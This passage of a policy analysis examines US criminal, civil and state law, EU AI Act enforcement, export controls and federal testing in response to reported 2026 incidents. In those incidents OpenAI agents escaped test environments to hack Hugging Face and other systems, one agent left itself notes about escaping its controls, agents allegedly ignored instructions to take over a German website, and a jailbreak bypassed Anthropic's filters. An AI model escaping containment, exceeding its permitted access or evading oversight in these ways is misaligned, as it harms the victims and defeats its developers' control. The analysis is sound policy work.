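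The wording they quote is a problem for their argument because "recklessly" describes the damage, while the access still has to be intentional. The offence would cover someone who breaks in on purpose and recklessly causes damage, but not a company that carelessly lets something escape, at least on the ordinary reading.

Their best precedent has the same limit, because it rested on intentional access. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed computers at universities and military sites. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, although the program had spread without further direction from him and he hadn't meant to do damage. The court held that intending the access was enough, and Morris had written the program to get into other people's machines. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, wanted the models to break into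 practice targets inside an environment they thought was closed.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could say it didn't know they were capable of it. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If so, it is already hard to believe that the company didn't know. Still, criminal law usually distinguishes between knowing that something might happen and knowing that it will. Someone who runs a test knowing there is a one-in-fifty chance of escape takes a risk, perhaps a reckless one, but does not intend the escape. Kajunju's argument would be strong if escapes became so common that a company could expect one from every large test.

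Anthropic's case is even harder to prosecute. Techdirt notes that in some of its tests the models were told they were in a simulation, so the models had reason to treat what they found outside as part of the exercise. Even a court willing to look for intent in a model might not find any.

The Justice Department is thus a guardrail against people who use AI to break into computers, the threat the June order describes. It is a poor guardrail against a developer losing control of its own AI, the danger Amodei and Bengio discussed at the Security Council.

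### Loss and civil liability

Prosecutors would have little difficulty proving loss. Under the Act, loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems, and for many purposes only $5,000 of loss within a year is required. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents, and its investigators' time alone probably cost more than $5,000.

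A victim can also sue under the Act, but only for a violation of it, so the question of intent arises again. Congress barred suits under the Act for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. A victim whose complaint is that OpenAI carelessly built a dangerous model would therefore have to rely on another law.

Negligence is a much better fit than hacking law, partly because it doesn't require intent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that a plaintiff would have to show that the company failed to take precautions against a harm it could have foreseen, and that each new incident would make the next easier to foresee. But courts in many states are reluctant to compensate financial losses when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. A company that spent two weeks checking its servers might therefore recover nothing, while a hospital whose patients suffered when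 an agent shut down its computers would have a good case.

Victims may also have reasons not to sue. After the attack, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its restricted cybersecurity programme, and Delangue publicly thanked the company for its collaboration. Another party asked a court in September to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. The complaint holds OpenAI "responsible for the conduct of its agents", and OpenAI calls it without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

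### Who opened a case

No federal prosecution of OpenAI or Anthropic over these incidents had become public by early December 2026. The Justice Department may be investigating the incidents, since federal criminal investigations are often secret. The FTC is the federal agency known to be investigating, and it can use consumer law but not hacking law.

In Congress, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee wrote to OpenAI in July. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, later cited warnings of "existential risks" in a letter to Altman, and a subcommittee began to investigate OpenAI's handling of the breach, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Congressional committees can embarrass a company and draft laws, but they cannot penalise it.

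The states moved faster. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, 15 attorneys general told the company to preserve its records of the breach, including notes its agent had left itself about escaping its controls, as Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. Alabama opened an investigation that month. Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year before, later served the company with a subpoena over the hack, as Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

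California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance (interference with rights that a whole community shares). He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80-odd incidents. The complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

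Bonta doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to hack Hugging Face for either of his claims, so he avoids the obstacle that federal prosecutors face. The penalties may be small, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities he has sued. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, though it could be far higher if the judge counted every misled customer separately. His request for an order to end the nuisance is more important, because a judge could use it to require safeguards before the next test.

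The White House wants Congress to bar states from regulating AI development but let them keep their general consumer laws. Bonta is using general laws to change how a company develops AI, so it isn't clear whether his case would still be allowed. If Congress wrote a strict ban, it would remove the most direct American legal response to the intrusion so far.

Federal prosecutors often agree to suspend a charge without a trial if a company pays, reforms and reports on its progress, but they first need a crime to charge. Boeing made such a deal in 2021 and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over its 737 MAX aircraft. It was charged with conspiring to deceive the Federal Aviation Administration, which had to evaluate the aircraft. Prosecutors could bring that charge because the regulator had asked for information before the aircraft flew. No federal agency has to approve a frontier model, so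 an AI developer has fewer occasions to commit that kind of crime.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act does not depend on finding a criminal. It places duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest ones apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must:

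- test and evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay;
- keep the model and the equipment it runs on secure.

These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company that broke its duties "intentionally or negligently". A company that was merely careless about containing its models could therefore be fined under the AI Act, if the Act covers the activity, even though it has a good defence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

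Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

By comparison, an American court can usually fine a company convicted of a felony up to $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. If the intrusion had cost its victims $5 million and earned the hacker nothing, the maximum fine for one offence would be $10 million. The threat is greater than these figures suggest, because a criminal conviction carries a stigma that a regulatory fine does not, and the company may lose its government contracts. Still, the maximum European fine is far higher for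 a large developer.

The Commission has used its new powers cautiously. Henna Virkkunen said in Dublin in October that the AI Office had requested information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this. The Office had already received documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered but found them insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

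On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports both points and adds that officials had asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

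In September the European Commission was investigating a May incident in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. Its spokesperson said that OpenAI had sent an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). This incident is closer to the critics' idea of cross-border risk than the Hugging Face intrusion, because an American company's agents allegedly did the harm in Germany.

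### The research exemption

The companies have a serious defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the summer's incidents all happened during evaluations, not in ordinary commercial use. OpenAI says that one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype it never meant to release, and Axios reported that this model carried out most of the attack. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers were contesting whether the Act covered the incidents.

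Legislators created the exemption so that a university or start-up wouldn't need a compliance department before it had a product. The exemption also encourages the tests that regulators want, because developers might stop looking for dangerous behavior if they feared a fine whenever a model showed it in the laboratory.

But the Commission can point to the Act's text, which tells developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. That word would have very little effect if everything before release were exempt. OpenAI also contrasts the other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the "pre-release" prototype, which implies that Sol was already on the market, where the duties clearly apply. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even if they occurred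 in internal research.

The Act also says that testing in "real world conditions" is not exempt. It uses the phrase for a planned trial outside the laboratory, such as trying out a product on real users, so the phrase does not easily fit an escape, even one that reached Hugging Face's servers. The Commission's argument about Sol seems stronger, though OpenAI can answer that the prototype was mainly responsible and that the duties may not apply to it.

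If the companies win this dispute, European law will have the same gap as US law. If a developer lost control of a model on its own premises and the model attacked someone abroad, no regulator in Europe or the United States could punish the developer for failing to contain it unless a more general law applied. The most capable models would then be supervised least in the months before release.

Even if the July tests turn out to be exempt, the Commission could still fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers to its October requests for information.

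### Whether Europe fills the gap

Critics of the American position can read these events as proof that foreign regulators have to do what the US government won't. Federal prosecutors have so far announced no charges over the intrusion, while the Commission can demand evidence from American companies and impose fines large enough to matter to them. If that leads OpenAI to contain its tests better, Americans will benefit too, but the United States would be relying on a foreign safeguard while telling other countries that they don't need one.

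Defenders can answer that national regulation should work this way, with each government policing the companies that do business on its territory. OpenAI now has to answer to the FTC, several states and Brussels, and this required no treaty. The companies also disclosed the July intrusions themselves, and in August OpenAI slowed its model development and started overhauling its research systems before any regulator ordered it to.

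The defenders are right that a state needs no treaty to regulate a foreign company that sells there. But the Commission's authority comes from treaties through which 27 countries gave up the right to make some of these rules alone, and the AI Act binds all of them. Estonia or Ireland acting separately would find it much harder to threaten OpenAI with the loss of the whole European market. European AI regulation therefore rests on a binding arrangement between states, of the type that Kratsios rejects for the world. The comparison has limits, because the EU also has a parliament and a court that no global AI agency would have. It shows that common rules can work among countries that already share institutions, but that is far from showing that the United States and China could agree on any.

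The critics' reading also has a weakness, because Europe fills the gap mostly for Europeans. The Act concerns systemic risks at EU level, and the Commission wanted to know about victims in the EU, much as an American agency counts harm to Americans. European rules help Australia, whose health database an OpenAI agent entered, only if the same safeguards happen to protect it. Since 2001 the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has covered computers abroad whose use affects American commerce or communications. But an Australian victim would face the same problem of intent as Hugging Face, and would depend on an American prosecutor taking the case.

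European enforcement also depends on whether the US government will tolerate it. The administration has already used tariffs to press the EU over its digital rules, and fining OpenAI several hundred million euros could start another trade dispute. A treaty recognising each other's AI rules would reduce that risk. Without one, the Commission has to weigh the safety of Europeans against possible costs to European exporters.

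The critics' reading fits the evidence better for now, though the Commission has not yet opened a formal case. The German incident is the clearest example. OpenAI reported it to the Commission, and European law includes a duty to report serious incidents. No general US federal law requires developers to report serious incidents to the government. Even if the United States had promised Germany by treaty to pass on such warnings, it might have had none to pass on, because it had not required American companies to report them.

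## The 18-day withdrawal of two American models

A month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the US government showed that it could stop an AI model without charging anyone with a crime. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners everywhere access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company switched them off for all users, including Americans, and the department withdrew its order 18 days later. The episode is the best evidence for Trump's claim in September that he already had "REGULATORY power" over AI companies and could prevent things that were only "potentially bad", although the guardrail in this case was the Commerce Department, not the Department of Justice.

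### From release to return

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which the company says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was the public version, with filters that block dangerous cybersecurity tasks. A person close to the company told Reuters that US officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

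Within three days, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and builds its own models. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). About a day later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

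Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but gave no technical details. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks said the jailbreak amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account, in which Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model that Anthropic tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. If so, the order denied Chinese intelligence very little that this technique could have provided. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only what Amazon had reported.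 A government that has just learned of one way around a safeguard can reasonably worry about others.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown also set back the cyber capabilities of American allies. Foreign organisations had to wait longer than some American ones to get Mythos back. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to give more partners access to Mythos, including some abroad.

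To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson of the New York Times reported that Lutnick kept the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Lutnick thus used a letter to obtain from one company a kind of reporting duty that no general federal law places on AI developers.

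### How the order worked

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It usually does this by publishing lists, but it can also privately notify a company that the company now needs a licence, in what officials call an "is-informed" letter. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

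Lutnick cited a BIS regulation on military intelligence and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies. Under those rules, an order of this kind goes through the following steps:

1. **Decision.** The Commerce Department can act alone. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through a review by other agencies and did not need one, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications.
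2. **Finding.** The regulation, BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, requires an "unacceptable risk" that the item will serve military intelligence in China, Russia, four other named countries or places under embargo, such as Iran. The 2018 Act covers technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States".
3. **Notice.** The duty begins when the company gets the letter. BIS need not hold a hearing or publish anything, and under the military-intelligence rule it starts from a presumption that it will refuse a licence.
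4. **Appeal.** The company has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary, whose decision is final, under BIS's *Part 756*. The order stays in force meanwhile unless he suspends it. In June this would have meant asking Kessler to overrule Lutnick, his own superior.
5. **Courts.** Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to challenge agency decisions. A judge can still consider whether officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but the government may show the judge classified evidence that the other side never sees.

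A company that ignores the order risks criminal and civil penalties, so the Justice Department would enter only at the end, to prosecute.

Lutnick's order doesn't fit these rules well. A risk that Russian or Chinese spies will use a model doesn't obviously justify denying it to a nurse in Canada. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

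The 2018 Act raises another difficulty, because it lets the Commerce Secretary control only technologies that several agencies have already identified together, through a process that must include public comment. The department could argue that it met this requirement in 2018, when it listed AI among 14 broad categories of technology and invited comments, but such a general category is a weak basis for singling out two models eight years later.

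Lutnick used the Act to act alone, but the same section, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires the State Department to propose that the groups of countries that coordinate export controls also control any technology identified this way. If a group does not agree within three years, American officials may reconsider whether to keep the control. Congress evidently expected controls to work better when other countries share them. The main group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is non-binding, works by consensus and includes Russia, so a proposal to keep American models from Russian intelligence would probably fail there.

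### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

When someone in Nairobi uses Fable, they send a question to a server and get an answer back, but the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) stay on servers that Anthropic or its cloud suppliers control. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

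Lutnick had a stronger legal case for barring foreign employees who could handle the weights themselves. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as sending it to that person's country. But Rozenshtein notes that a ban limited to those employees might have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

One plausible argument for a wider ban rests on the law's definition of technology, which Rozenshtein points out includes information "necessary" for developing or using controlled items. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might therefore be an export, even if access to the model is not. This would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all use by foreigners only if Anthropic's filters were too weak for anything narrower to work, which the two sides dispute.

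The other argument is that enough access might transfer the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because BIS's rules do not treat showing a foreigner the machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why similarly slow and uncertain extraction from a chatbot should count.

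No court ruled on the order's legality while it was in force. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and called the damage to its business "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which made most of the company's requests to the court unnecessary. Kessler then told the House committee that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. Threatening to use legally doubtful powers can still be effective, because a developer must lose weeks of sales or risk prosecution before it can test them in court. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it and negotiated.

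### Why it was so fast

Supporters of governing AI through domestic agencies can cite the June withdrawal as a success. Two models became unavailable worldwide about a day after officials heard of a problem. No treaty body could have done that. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can report a violation to their board, which can refer it to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks said, the order protected hospitals and banks in countries whose governments had not discussed it.

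But the withdrawal was fast as much because of where the models were as because of who gave the order. Anthropic is an American company and could turn them off at the source, whereas Commerce could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded. The department also acted on a warning from a private company, three days after officials had reportedly approved the release. Either the government's testers had missed the problem, or officials had changed their minds about how serious it was.

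Export law also governs who receives a technology, not what an American developer does with it at home. DW reported that in June the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. The next month, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face intrusion during an internal test, so vetting customers could not have prevented it. The power used in June therefore offers some protection against misuse by outsiders, but little against developers losing control of their own models.

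### One official's decision, everyone's access

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick with 12 questions. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, what criteria Anthropic must meet, and who would decide when it had met them. A company under a published rule could answer these questions for itself. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, later complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

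Because there were no published criteria, nobody outside the government could rule out favouritism. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon since February, and personality differences made the June clash worse, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). By 2 September Lutnick was saying that the company was "back on the right side". Less than two weeks later Trump attacked Amodei by name. Kessler insists that the decision came from an evaluation of risk, and he may be right. But Lutnick's phrase describes the company's relations with officials, and outsiders cannot check whether those relations affected the decision.

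Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a working jailbreak would help criminals, but the standard for judging jailbreaks need not be secret. After the episode, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. A government could publish such a scale, and the score at which it would intervene, without revealing any technique. It should not let the developers write the scale alone, because they benefit from low scores.

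Foreigners had almost no say. BIS allows appeals from "any person directly and adversely affected", and the rule does not mention nationality, so a customer in Berlin might have been able to appeal. But Lutnick had written only to Anthropic, and customers learned the letter's contents from the press. Foreign governments could complain through diplomats, and some could have complained to Lutnick in person when he was with Trump at the G7 summit in France the following week. The rules did not require him to consider their complaints.

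Foreign users were helped by the fact that Americans had lost the models too. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, had asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Members of Congress and an American customer followed. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, Americans would have kept both models and most of that pressure would not have existed. The 26 June exemption began with American organisations, which suggests that Americans' access would have come first. This is the externality problem in the form that Pakistan's foreign minister feared. The next order could be much harder on foreigners, because every developer now has a reason to build a nationality check.

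### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic shows how much protection courts offer against this kind of discretion. The military had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would not accept limits on lawful uses. In late February 2026, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

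Hegseth used two statutes, so the case split between two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" and could state no reason for thinking the company would sabotage its model. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* quotes her finding that neither the statute nor the Constitution allowed such penalties for criticising the government.

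The other designation went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job (Krumins 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Katsas had said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

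Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. Together they suggest that a judge may stop officials who punish a company for its opinions but may defer to them when they say they don't trust its technology. The "black box" reasoning especially favors the government because it would apply to any frontier model. A company facing another order like the June export order also could not count on a judgment in time. That order was over in 18 days, while Lin's final ruling came almost six months after the designation.

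The designation didn't stop anyone abroad from using Claude, but it matters for cross-border risk because the US government demanded fewer restrictions on Claude in March and more in June. Both demands may make sense to an American security official, but a foreign government that wanted limits on autonomous weapons and uninterrupted access to tools for defending its networks might not have chosen either.

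### Measures short of a shutdown

Martijn Rasser, a technology and national-security analyst, argues that the United States has no option between doing nothing and turning a model off. He wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of frontier models, with funding, safeguards against industry capture, and emergency powers written for AI. It would treat all developers alike and use remedies proportionate to the danger. He also wants it to work towards mutual recognition with allies, in which governments accept one another's assessments instead of repeating them.

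Critics usually object that companies or politicians would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that what happened in June already looked like capture, because one technology company's unvalidated claims led to the shutdown of another company's product. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers the present system, but it doesn't show that Congress could insulate the new agency from the president, who, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, can probably dismiss whoever runs it.

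The settlement with Anthropic supports Rasser's view that milder remedies exist. The company blocked one technique with a new filter, and the government let vetted organisations use Mythos before others. Under Rasser's system, an agency could have ordered Anthropic to add the filter by a deadline and shut the models down only if necessary. Whether this would have been safe depends on how severe the jailbreak was, which is why he stresses the need for a trusted assessor.

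An American agency could do all of this to a model on American servers without foreign partners, but it would need their help to treat foreigners fairly. American officials can list trusted American power companies fairly quickly, but they know much less about which Polish grid operators or Kenyan banks to trust. The Polish and Kenyan governments could vouch for them. The agency would need partners even more for dangerous models developed abroad, because it couldn't order a fix for those at all.

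Foreign partners could also provide some of the independence that Congress can't guarantee. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but the British government had no formal part in the June decision. If the United States had agreed to share its evidence with the institute before or soon after an emergency order, the institute, whose staff the president cannot dismiss, could have said whether the danger was real.

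Such an arrangement can be binding without creating a global regulator. Under a 1998 agreement, updated in 2017, the United States and the European Union rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, and each can still keep a dangerous drug off its own market. A similar agreement on AI would let the American agency keep its power to stop a model, but would require it to explain its decisions to at least some of the governments whose citizens lose access.

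## Federal model testing and the companies' voluntary commitments

Anthropic reportedly let officials test Fable 5 before its release in June, but no law required it to. The federal government tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with companies, and its main testing office cannot order a company to do anything.

### The testing centre

That office is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It took its present name in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'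 Safety Accord* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in August 2024, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described as the first of their kind. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then, the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to the announcement in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put speed ahead of guardrails.

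In a typical test, the centre's staff give a model tasks that would help an attacker, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. They also look for ways round its safeguards and tell the developer what they find. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" the centre concentrates on. It doesn't mention loss of control, although the centre has recently issued advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. The staff also examine foreign models for hidden back doors.

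CAISI cannot demand access to a model, subpoena a company's records, delay a release or impose a fine. A developer can legally refuse to work with it. It has somewhat more influence over what the government buys, because it helps the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, evaluate AI models.

The centre is also supposed to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It may still test honestly, but this instruction gives foreign regulators some reason to be wary when the centre finds an American model safe.

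### The May dispute and the June order

In the spring, some administration officials publicly compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours before, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a version of it privately on 2 June.

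Accounts differ on how much changed in those 12 days. The lobbying firm BGR calls the final order "scaled-back" in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), whereas Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. Most importantly, both the May draft and the final order rule out mandatory licensing, so if Sacks feared an FDA for AI, the draft had already addressed that concern.

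Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns defence against hackers. Trump gave the military and civilian agencies 30 days to start strengthening their networks. He told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could find software flaws and distribute fixes.

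Officials had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of frontier models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials and the developer choose those partners together.

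Because the definition relies on a benchmark of hacking ability, it will miss some dangerous models, such as one that could help someone design a pathogen but is poor at breaking into computers. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements, but the order does not explicitly give the centre a role. It only requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the head of NIST.

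The review also comes late. It would not have covered the internal prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack because, according to OpenAI, the company never meant to release that model.

### What the military requires

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) dates it 5 June, although some accounts give 6 June. The memorandum has more force than the order because it governs what the military and intelligence agencies buy, and as customers they can insist on terms.

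The public text of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires these agencies to test AI systems for security and reliability and to draw up standard testing methods within 120 days. The Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Contracts must ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must drop suppliers that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum has few provisions for companies that don't sell to these agencies, beyond an invitation to help protect American models from theft. A classified annex was due by early September and may add other requirements.

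Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes the two June documents as a turn towards caution. The privacy group EPIC disagrees about the memorandum. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. The testing duties are real, as Klare says. But Trump also cancelled a Biden memorandum whose accompanying guidance had listed uses of AI that agencies must avoid, and the new restrictions fall more heavily on suppliers than on the armed forces. The required tests mainly show whether a system works for its American users, so a model could pass all of them and still be dangerous when others use it.

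### A framework nobody outside can read

The June order's 60-day period ended on 1 August, so officials had July to agree on release standards with developers. On 4 August they met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. They completed the framework but did not publish it. Smaller AI companies were unhappy because they couldn't easily prepare for rules they hadn't seen.

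The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues that the framework amounts to licensing in practice. Formally this is wrong, because the June order forbids a licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department had just forced two Anthropic models off the market, so developers had good reason to fear what would happen if they skipped the review, and might volunteer for that reason.

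Officials have a fair reason to keep the benchmark secret. If they published it, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the government. This does not explain why they also withheld the rest of the procedure, such as how a company asks for a review or what happens when officials find a problem. Without those details, foreign governments can't rely on the procedure, and outsiders can't tell whether a company has followed it.

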